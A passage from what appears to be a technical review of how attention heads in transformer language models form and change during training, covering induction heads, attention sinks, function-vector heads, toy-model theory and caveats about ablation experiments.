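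The law is hard to test on newer models, mainly because the weights from the relevant part of training no longer exist. If OLMo's sequences have 2,048 tokens, the law predicts onset at about 1.3 billion tokens, or 300 updates, but the first available checkpoint is at 4 billion tokens. For OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the same institute, the first checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found that it already had induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox left out BLOOM, another open model, because its published checkpoints probably all come after the change. Such models can only show that the heads formed before a certain point in training, which is consistent with nearly any version of the law.

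A developer could fix this by saving a checkpoint every 20 updates or so for the first 2,000 updates. For a model with Pythia's settings, the law predicts that the prefix-matching score starts to rise near update 390, and these checkpoints would be close enough together to test that. Repeating the run with a different batch size, and with contexts of 8,000 tokens or more, would show whether the exponents still hold at the settings large models use.

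## What makes a head form?

Batch size and context size roughly predict when induction heads appear, but they don't explain why the heads form or why they form so abruptly. To find the cause, researchers have altered the model's architecture, its activations during training and its training data to see whether head formation changes. Others have worked out the course of training mathematically in very simple models.

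Olsson and colleagues checked whether scheduled changes in training settings could explain the phase change in their models. The phase change did not coincide with any such change in the learning rate or in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small.

### A built-in view of the previous token

An induction head normally depends on an earlier head, because the key at the position of B has to contain information about A. Olsson and colleagues built this information into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ mixes the key at every position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

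$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

The model learns one number $\alpha^h$ per head, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When this value is near 1, the head works as usual. When it is near 0, the key at B is almost the key of A, so a query from the second A matches it. A single head can then perform induction without a previous-token head.

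With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, which they otherwise lack. In models with two or more layers, the jump came earlier than usual. This suggests that part of the normal delay is the time a model needs to learn the previous-token step.

Olsson and colleagues had considered a rival explanation, that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to pass information between layers, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. The one-layer result also shows that the jump does not require this, because a one-layer model has no later heads to pass information to. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, and conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump.

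### Parts held fixed during training

Removing a head from a trained model shows what the model needs now, which may differ from what it needed to learn. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) therefore held chosen activations fixed from the start of training while the rest of the model learned. This method, which they call clamping, comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch particular neurons on or off.

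Their models had two layers of heads and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the third image's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to copy the answer from the context. It first learned to assign equal probability to the two labels in the context, which gives 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

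Singh and colleagues then trained models with a single induction head and supplied different parts of the mechanism from the start:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
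| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the abrupt change comes mainly from three parts developing together: the previous-token head, matching (done by the induction head's QK circuit) and copying (done by its OV circuit). Earlier accounts had focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy to learn.

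To show how this could happen, they extended a toy model by Jermyn and Shlegeris in which the output is a product of separately learned vectors. The effect already appears with single numbers. Suppose a model must learn $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that their product is 1, with this loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

The rates for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. While $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, changing $a$ barely affects the loss, so $a$ barely changes. If all three start at 0.01, they take 98 units of time to reach 0.5 under these equations, and only 1.4 more to reach 0.9. Fixing $c$ at 1 from the start reduces the time to reach 0.5 to 4.1 units, and fixing $b$ at 1 as well reduces it to 0.7 and removes the plateau.

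Singh and colleagues also used clamping to explain why some data delayed the formation of induction heads. The heads formed later when the data had more image classes or more labels. When the researchers isolated matching and copying, they found that extra classes slowed only matching and extra labels slowed only copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

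The experiments are also relevant to Nanda's question of why a particular head takes on a job. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Each could learn the task when it was the only one of the eight active during training, though at different speeds. Head 3 learned fastest alone, and in the full model it also formed first and became the strongest. Its starting weights may have given it an advantage. But head 1 was the third slowest alone and the second to form in the full model, so the other heads must also influence the order.

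These models are far smaller than any current language model and learned only one artificial task. The clamped parts were also perfect from the first step, which never happens in ordinary training. Singh and colleagues therefore say only that the interaction may explain the phase change.

### Training samples that strengthen a head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* moved the question to natural text and asked which training samples make a head form. The method estimates how a head's score would change if one sample counted slightly more in training. For a sample $z$, the influence is

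$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ contains only the head's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. The researchers approximate $H$ because computing it exactly would take too much compute. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ estimates how upweighting the sample would shift the head's weights, and $\nabla_\theta f$ converts that shift into a change in the score $f$. For induction heads, $f$ measures how much the head directly raises the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences.

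An estimate of this kind can be wrong, so the researchers checked it by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 most influential. Ignoring the gradients from these samples delayed or weakened the induction head, while inserting extra copies of them made it form faster. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores under both treatments, so the selected samples mainly affected how fast the heads formed.

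Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files, computer code and strings of meaningless characters. This fits the finding that induction heads need repeated word pairs, but the method might only count repetitions. To check, the researchers inserted other samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, also matched for source and other properties. These had a weaker effect, so something besides short repetitions matters, although the control does not identify it.

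Samples selected for one induction head also strengthened other induction heads in the same model. Patterns from one model's influential samples also worked in models of other sizes. The researchers used a language model to extract patterns from 2,000 influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest, the increase was 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on that model's own influential samples. For two OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they only inspected the top samples and did not retrain.

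Influential samples are spread evenly over training, which suggests that no unusual batch triggers the abrupt change. But this even spread is partly expected, because developers normally shuffle the training text. The published algorithm also scores all samples against one set of weights, so a sample's score does not depend on when the model saw it.

The researchers randomly chose 95% of the samples in a 100-step window to mask, so the remaining 5% still had the usual mixture of text. The head kept growing, which shows that it can develop for a while on much less data, but not that it could form without influential samples.

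In-context learning rose and fell along with the induction heads in these experiments. The researchers treat this as causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning, but grant that hidden common causes are possible. For example, removing repetitive text changes the training of the whole model and could weaken other components that use repetition.

### Training reduced to three numbers

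*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how an induction head forms in a model simple enough for mathematical proofs. The model reads $N$ item-label pairs, then sees one of the items again and must output its label. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer, and no MLPs. Each head has one combined query-key matrix and no value matrix, and each layer concatenates its output with its input instead of adding the two.

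If items and labels are vectors with $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 for $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can nevertheless change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model. The proof assumes the following:

- All weights start at zero.
- Each update uses the average gradient over all possible data.
- Rotating all the items, all the labels or all the position vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

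If a rotation does not change the data, it cannot change the average gradient either. Only a few simple matrices are unchanged by these rotations, and 19 numbers, called "pseudo-parameters", are enough to describe all the weights built from them.

When Muşat and colleagues trained the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, only three of these numbers became large. The first, $\alpha$, makes each label attend to the item before it, like a previous-token head. The second, $\beta$, makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches it. The third, $\gamma$, makes the model output the label it has found. These three numbers correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues isolated. When training could change only these three numbers, the model learned in almost the same way, and slightly faster.

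Muşat and colleagues then derived how long each number takes to exceed one half. For this they assume that the other 16 stay at zero, which the experiments support but the theory does not prove. They also assume that training proceeds continuously, that all the input vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and that the final item always comes from the last pair. The result is

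$$T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha, \qquad T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

$\Theta(N^2)$ means that, for large $N$, the time grows in proportion to $N^2$, up to constant factors. Doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form.

The order follows from what each part can contribute while the others are still missing:

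1. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up a share of about $1/N$, which gives the model a small benefit from outputting the average, so $\gamma$ grows first.
2. The second layer now benefits from attending to the right label. But the untrained first layer has brought each label only a faint trace of its item, also of order $1/N$. The gradient for $\beta$ is therefore of order $1/N^2$, which causes the long wait.
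3. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, better attention in the first layer reduces the loss considerably, and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

This is compatible with the law of Aoyama and colleagues, in which doubling the context cuts the number of updates by about a third, because the toy task leaves out a benefit of longer contexts. The model makes one scored prediction per sequence, so a longer context only adds wrong labels to search through. In natural text, a longer context also adds repetitions, which offset the difficulty of the search.

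The theory leaves out MLPs, random starting weights, noise from small batches and everything else a language model learns at the same time. It also covers only one head per layer, so it cannot predict which of several heads would learn the role.

### A simpler solution that causes delay

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence has its own random probabilities, so the model must estimate them from the context. If token $i$ has appeared $N_i$ times with a successor, and $j$ was that successor $c_{ij}$ times, the best estimate is

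$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $k$ is the number of different tokens. With two tokens, eight occurrences of $i$ and seven cases in which $j$ followed, the estimate is $8/10$. An induction head can come close to this if it attends to all the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of $i$, instead of just one.

The transformers learned in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. They then based their predictions on how often each token appeared in the sequence, ignoring order. After a long plateau, they rapidly switched to counting pairs of tokens. One-layer models never reached this last stage.

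Edelman and colleagues tested whether the simpler, intermediate solution helps or hinders the formation of the induction head. They trained models on sequences in which the frequencies of single tokens carried no useful information. These models learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The simpler solution therefore seems to delay the induction head.

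A possible explanation comes from a simplified model with one set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and another for how the second layer matches tokens. The first step of training moves the second layer towards the right solution, but pushes the first layer mostly towards looking at the current token, which is enough for counting frequencies. The first layer looks mainly at the previous token only after the second step, once matching has begun to work.

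The calculation also predicts that, on the way to the solution, the first layer will favour looking back an odd number of tokens, even though only looking back one helps. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in their actual transformers, shortly before the final drop in loss. Because the prediction is so specific, its success is better evidence for the theory than a matching loss curve would be.

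Other parts of the theory fit less well. The simplified model spends little or no time on the frequency solution, and the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in the transformers. The proof that two steps are enough also requires switching to specially chosen sequences after the first step. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the study assumes unlimited training data.

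### Do the explanations agree?

Singh, Muşat and Edelman and their colleagues all attribute the sudden change mainly to the way the parts of an induction head depend on each other. Each part is nearly useless alone, so it receives a weak training signal until the others begin to work, and then they reinforce each other. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes training as accumulating steadily and causing the change once it reaches a threshold. This is compatible with the other accounts, but accumulation alone would not explain why the head strengthens suddenly rather than steadily.

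The studies differ on whether partial solutions help a head form. In all three artificial tasks, the model first learns to spread its prediction over what has occurred in the context. Muşat and colleagues see this as a step towards the induction head, because it trains the output weight that the head will need. In the Markov-chain task, however, removing the partial solution made learning faster. Both results could be right, because Edelman and colleagues' simplified model has no separate output weight to prepare, and counting frequencies draws its first layer to the wrong position. Whether a partial solution helps may depend on which weights it shares with the full one.

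Both theories also have the previous-token step completed last, but this does not seem to hold in language models. In the four retrained Pythia models, the periods in which researchers found previous-token heads forming ended 100 to 800 steps before those for induction heads. Information about the previous token has other uses in natural text, such as predicting a word from the last two, so these heads probably form because of those uses. The abrupt change would then have to come from matching and copying. Singh and colleagues' experiments show that these two parts are enough to produce an abrupt change, at least in their small models.

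### Heads with other jobs

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also tested previous-token heads in the same four Pythia models, scoring them by their average attention to the preceding token. Removing the most influential samples again slowed the heads' formation, and repeating them sped it up. The method therefore works for at least one other type of head. It shows which data promote a head's formation, but does not test whether interacting parts cause an abrupt change.

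Chen and colleagues (2024) studied syntax in masked language models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Attention to grammatical structure emerged abruptly in these models, and interventions during training changed both the attention and the models' behaviour. They intervened mainly by adding a term to the loss, which is less direct than clamping an activation.

The clamping experiments and both mathematical theories cover only induction. Previous-token heads would be a useful test of these explanations because they don't depend on an earlier head. If abrupt formation requires several heads to develop together, previous-token heads should form gradually in one-layer models, where induction heads cannot form. An abrupt rise there would mean that the cause can lie within a single head, perhaps because its queries and keys are also useful only together.

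Researchers could run a test closer to Singh and colleagues' design on name-mover heads. They could supply the S-inhibition heads' signal from the start of training and see whether name movers form earlier and more gradually. Pythia-160M would be a practical model for this experiment because it learns the IOI task and is small enough to retrain.

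## Do heads keep their roles after they form?

Studies of how heads form often identify the heads that do a job at the end of training and trace them back, which misses any head that did the job earlier and then lost it. Researchers who test every head at every checkpoint find that models mostly keep an ability once they have it, but some of the heads responsible for it change. Tigges and colleagues saw this in the name-mover and successor heads of Pythia-160M.

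*When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a June 2026 preprint by Yongzhong Xu, has the most detailed record of whether induction heads keep their roles. Xu tested 8 to 10 checkpoints from a single training run of each of three models: Pythia-1B (128 heads), OLMo-1B (256 heads) and OLMoE (256 heads), a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

### A score for every head

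Xu's test text consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each contains a pair A B and ends with A again. From that last A, a head might attend to B (induction), to the first A (duplicate token), to the preceding token, to the first token of the text (attention sink), to the last A itself or to the tokens just before it. Xu's earlier paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* measures each pattern by its selectivity:

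$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ is the number of target positions. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1, and a head that puts 20% of its attention on one target scores 51. Xu counts a head as an induction head if it scores at least 50 and as an attention sink if it scores at least 30.

With 256 tokens and one target, this formula gives a score of at most 255, but Xu reports a score of 585 for an attention sink. Xu probably divides by the head's measured attention to other positions instead. If so, a score of 50 means that the head puts about 16% of its attention on the target. The difference matters little when a score drops from 156 to 1, but it affects which heads are just above or below a threshold.

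### Induction heads that drop out

To measure how much the set of induction heads changes, Xu compares the heads that pass at the first checkpoint where any do with those that pass at the end. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number in either:

$$J(E, F) = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E \cup F|}$$

Xu's counts imply that Pythia-1B had five induction heads at 6 billion tokens and three at the end. Head 4 in layer 4 (L4·H4) and head 1 in layer 7 (L7·H1) were in both sets. Together the sets contain $5 + 3 - 2 = 6$ heads, so the overlap is $2/6$, or 0.33. OLMoE's overlap is 0.29, which is consistent with five early heads, four final ones and two in both. OLMo's overlap is 0.33, the same as Pythia-1B's, but Xu attributes it to heads joining the set without any leaving.

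The biggest changes were in OLMoE. The scores of its two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 at 20 billion tokens to 3 and 1 at the end of training. Another head's score rose from 25 to 165. In Pythia-1B, L7·H0 was not an induction head at first but finished with a score of 113.

The overlap figures are less informative than these individual changes because the sets are so small. One of Pythia's strongest early heads, L5·H7, fell from 164 to about 50, the threshold. If it had counted as a final induction head, the overlap would have been $3/6$, or 0.5. Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 with thresholds from 30 to 100.

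The OLMo figures are also consistent only if at least one head passed early and later stopped passing. Three heads passed at 23 billion tokens, but one of the three final heads did not pass until the last checkpoint.

The heads that change roles will probably differ between training runs. When Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six random seeds, each version used different heads for the same retrieval task. These heads were all in layer 0 in one version and mostly in the last three layers in the others.

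### What happens to the heads that change

A head can lose an attention pattern and still contribute to the task. Xu tested this by setting groups of heads to zero and measuring how often the model still predicted B. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Heads removed | Early checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Three that lost the induction pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
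| Pythia-1B | Final induction heads | not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | Those that lost the induction pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | L6·H1 alone (became a duplicate-token head) | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE | L10·H2 alone (became an attention sink) | not given | −0.3 |
| OLMoE | Those that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The heads that turned into attention sinks no longer mattered for the task, while those that turned into duplicate-token heads still did. OLMoE had heads of both kinds, so whether a model is dense or mixture-of-experts cannot explain the difference. But OLMoE is the only one of the three models in which induction heads became duplicate-token heads.

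Another OLMoE head, L3·H15, was a duplicate-token head throughout and never showed the induction pattern. Removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, while removing random heads in the same layer lowered it by an average of 0.48 points, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The effect of removing L3·H15 is therefore more than five standard deviations above the random-head average.

Xu explains this by treating duplicate detection as one step of induction, and attributes the idea to Olsson and colleagues. But in their account, a previous-token head performs the first step. A duplicate-token head may help in some other way, for instance by passing on the position of the first A, as such heads do in the IOI circuit. The ablation shows that the head matters, but we would need path patching to learn how it contributes.

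At the end of training, the intact models predicted B only 4% to 5% of the time, so a drop of 4 points is nearly the largest possible. The low baseline also makes small effects hard to detect, so Xu compared each result with four to eight random removals. Pythia's former induction heads may seem to no longer matter because other heads take over when one is removed (self-repair).

### An early sign of specialisation

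Xu also looked for a sign that a head is about to take on a role. For each head, he collected its output at the last A in all 2,000 sequences and measured how many directions these outputs span. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the resulting matrix, which give the strength of the outputs along perpendicular directions, then

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

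Xu calls this the participation ratio, but it is more often called the effective rank. It is 1 if all outputs lie along one direction and 10 if they are spread equally over ten. If one direction accounts for 90% and another for 10%, it is 1.4. The ratio tends to be low for a head that attends to the same thing in every sequence and high for one whose output depends on the content.

L4·H4, the strongest final induction head in Pythia-1B, developed as follows:

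| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 21 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 80 | 26.4 | 147.9 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The participation ratio rose at 0.54 billion tokens, and the selectivity first exceeded 50 at 6.3 billion. Xu reports that the ratio rose about 12 times earlier, but this factor largely reflects the gap between checkpoints. A separate measurement found that the highest-scoring head in Pythia-1B already had an induction score of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. If that head was L4·H4, the ratio rose at most four times earlier. The 2.1 billion figure is also closer to the 2 billion tokens that other studies found for Pythia.

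All ten final induction heads in the three models had a raised participation ratio by the time they passed the threshold. However, the ratio also rose in heads that later lost the induction pattern, and fell again as they lost it, so a raised ratio cannot be used to predict which heads will last.

It does not single out induction heads either, since many attention sinks and heads in the first two layers rank higher. The sinks may rank high partly because the formula ignores the size of the output, so a head that writes almost nothing can still have a high ratio if its output varies.

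### Why heads attend to the first token

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2024. They used the pattern to help models process very long texts by keeping the first tokens' keys and values while discarding those of other old tokens.

The usual explanation is that the first token gives a head somewhere to put its weight when nothing matches. If nearly all the weight goes there, the head's output is approximately

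$$\text{head}(x)_i \approx W_O\, v_1.$$

If the model has learned to make the first token's value $v_1$ very small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token suits this purpose because every later position can attend to it. It also cannot attend to later tokens, so its vector contains no information about them.

Another explanation is that idle heads help the model keep tokens distinct. Each time a head averages values from many positions, it makes the vectors at different positions a little more alike. In a deep model, this could blur the differences between tokens, and heads that attend to the first token would limit the mixing. Both explanations could be true. If the first is correct, sinks should become rarer when a head has another way to output nothing, such as weights that don't have to add up to one.

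Xu found no sinks in layer 0 or 1 of any model at any checkpoint. Sinks first appeared mainly in the middle layers, and reached layer 2 of OLMoE only about halfway through training. Xu suggests that a head doesn't need a way to do nothing until earlier layers have mixed information between positions.

Layer 0 may have a simpler explanation. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys, without adding positional information to the residual stream. The vector at the first position therefore looks like any other token's vector until layer 0 has processed it. This explains layer 1 less well, because layer 0 could already have made the first position's vector distinctive.

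### Sinks form later than induction heads

Induction heads and sinks developed separately, at least in OLMo and OLMoE. In OLMo-1B, three heads passed the induction threshold at 23 billion tokens, when Xu's table still shows no sinks. More than half of all heads were sinks by the checkpoint at 264 billion. In OLMoE, the corresponding checkpoints were at 20 billion tokens, its first, and 419 billion. Pythia-1B had both induction heads and some sinks at 6 billion tokens, but more than half of its heads were sinks only at the last checkpoint, at 300 billion.

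Unlike induction heads, sinks all kept their role once they formed. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia-1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE between the first checkpoint with sinks and the end of training.

Xu describes the growth of sinks as a sharp transition in OLMo and a gradual one in the other models. In OLMo the share of heads that are sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, two neighbouring checkpoints in the study. The whole change could have happened within a few billion tokens, but the data do not show this. Spread over the interval, the increase was no faster per token than in the other two models:

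| Model | Interval (billions of tokens) | Increase in share of sinks | Points per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 6 to 80 | 35 points | 0.48 |
| OLMo-1B | 117 to 264 | 63 points | 0.43 |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 | 39 points | 0.46 |

The last column is calculated from Xu's figures. OLMo's curve looks much steeper on Xu's logarithmic time axis because its rise came later in training. OLMo's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so there should be 69 more between the two that Xu compared, enough to show whether the change was abrupt.

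Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, assuming that both models were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. But the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists a different corpus for OLMo-1B, Dolma 1.7. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) report in *OLMoE* that DCLM makes up about 95% of OLMoE's data, and they also mention differences in training settings. OLMoE also normalises its queries and keys, which could directly affect how strongly heads attend to one token. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of using a mixture of experts.

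### How sinks distort counts of head types

By the end of training, 81% of OLMo-1B's heads counted as sinks, but some of them may still have other roles. Xu's test text is random, so it contains no series for a successor head to continue and no names for a name-mover head to copy. If such heads attend to the first token when the input they act on is absent, the test will count them as sinks.

Labelling each head by its strongest pattern makes this worse. A head that gives 70% of its attention to the first token and 25% to B would count as a sink, even though its induction score is about 64. Xu therefore screens for each pattern separately in models with many sinks.

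Counts of specialised heads are also hard to compare across models. Induction scores exceeded the level expected from noise in 26% of heads in Pythia-1B and 27% in OLMoE, but only 5% in OLMo-1B. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* links this variation more to how common sinks are in each model than to model size.

The same task can also depend on different attention patterns in different models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) applied the same procedure to IOI and three other tasks in these three models. The procedure worked in each model family, but the heads it identified did not correspond across families. A change in a head's attention pattern therefore does not reliably show that its role has changed.

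### From induction to function vectors

Some induction heads may take on a more general role. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families.

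To find function-vector heads, they first averaged each head's output over prompts with ten solved examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted the average output $\bar{a}_t$ for task $t$. A head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head output} = \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

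In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score. In the others, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But in most models, function-vector heads still had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models above 1 billion parameters lost no more accuracy on tasks with solved examples than when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more.

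The result does not directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls later in a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

Yin and Steinhardt followed heads' induction and function-vector scores through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

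Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations for why some function-vector heads start with high induction scores and later lose them. In the first, induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the order in which the two mechanisms appear, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. In the second, these heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

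The one-way pattern is limited evidence that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Induction heads form long before function-vector heads, so heads have little opportunity to change in the other direction. The groups are also small, since 2% of the heads in Pythia-1B is two or three. Yin and Steinhardt suggest a stronger test, which is to remove induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

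Their results also suggest another reading of Xu's ablations. A function-vector head has no examples to work with in a sequence of random tokens, so it might attend to the first token. The three heads in Pythia-1B that seemed to lose their role and become sinks could have become function-vector heads instead, and Xu's test would not have detected the change. Calculating their function-vector scores would show whether this happened.

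### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose an ability that its heads once supported. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial labelling task that the models could solve either by reading the label from the context or by memorising which label belongs to which image. The models first learned to use the context, but with more training they came to rely on memory, and in-context learning faded while the training loss kept falling.

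Language models have less opportunity to rely on memory instead of context, because they keep encountering text with names and facts they have not seen. Yin and Steinhardt found that the Pythia models' accuracy on tasks with solved examples kept rising throughout training.

The narrower ability to copy from a single random pair may still weaken. When Xu removed a few heads from early checkpoints of Pythia-1B and OLMoE, accuracy fell by more than 10 points, so the intact models must have been right more than 10% of the time. By the end of training, they were right only 4% to 5% of the time. The models may have later learned that seeing two random tokens together once is poor evidence for what comes next, but Xu did not investigate the decline.

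### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, to follow instructions or to reason in steps. Nanda hypothesizes that this training mostly adjusts existing circuits. The retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues studied largely kept their retrieval scores, which is consistent with this hypothesis.

Induction heads also stayed the same when a model was trained further on a different collection of text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a 124-million-parameter model trained first on one set of web pages, FineWeb, and then on another, OpenWebText. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the second stage, a Jaccard overlap of 1. The share of sinks also stayed at 20%. This was an easy test, because both sets are English web text and the second stage was short. Training on code or long chains of reasoning would change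 the data much more.

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning by looking for heads associated with eight functions, including retrieval, calculation and logical reasoning. They split 570 questions into 3,402 smaller steps and trained a classifier to tell from the heads' outputs which function each step required. For each function, they selected the heads that contributed most to the classifier's decision. The study covered six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 families.

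Suppressing these heads usually did more damage than suppressing the same number of random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on retrieval steps was 8% with the retrieval heads suppressed and 85% with random heads suppressed. The evidence was weaker for other functions. Suppressing the logic heads of Qwen3-8B left accuracy on logic steps at 22%, compared with 20% for random heads. The labels are also not very specific, because suppressing Llama's retrieval heads harmed its recall of facts slightly more than suppressing its recall heads did.

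These comparisons show which heads a finished model depends on, but not whether reasoning training created them. Finding that out would require running the same tests on the model before and after the training. If Nanda's hypothesis is right, most of the heads for logic or calculation should already be identifiable in the base model, and suppressing them there should harm the same steps. A head that matters only in the later model may have taken on a new role, and checkpoints from the reasoning training could show what it did before.

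## When does evidence about a head mislead?

Most findings about heads come from experiments that remove a head, replace its output with another, or search for a circuit. Each of these methods can give a clear result that leads to a wrong conclusion about the head. For example, Xu ablated the former induction heads in Pythia-1B, but this doesn't establish whether those heads had lost their role or other heads compensated for their removal.

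### Activations that the model never produces

Ablation, especially zero ablation, can give later layers inputs that they never received during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that it may be impossible for any input to produce the resulting combination of activations, so the model may respond erratically.

One such response involves no other head or MLP. Before unembedding, layer normalisation divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. If a head writes in a similar direction to other components, removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, and everything else in the stream counts for more. The logit of the correct token changes by

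$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect, the amount it adds to this logit itself. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

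Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token although the head had been helping, so the ablation alone would suggest that the head was harmful. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor at its original value, or patching single paths instead of whole components.

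### Other components that take over

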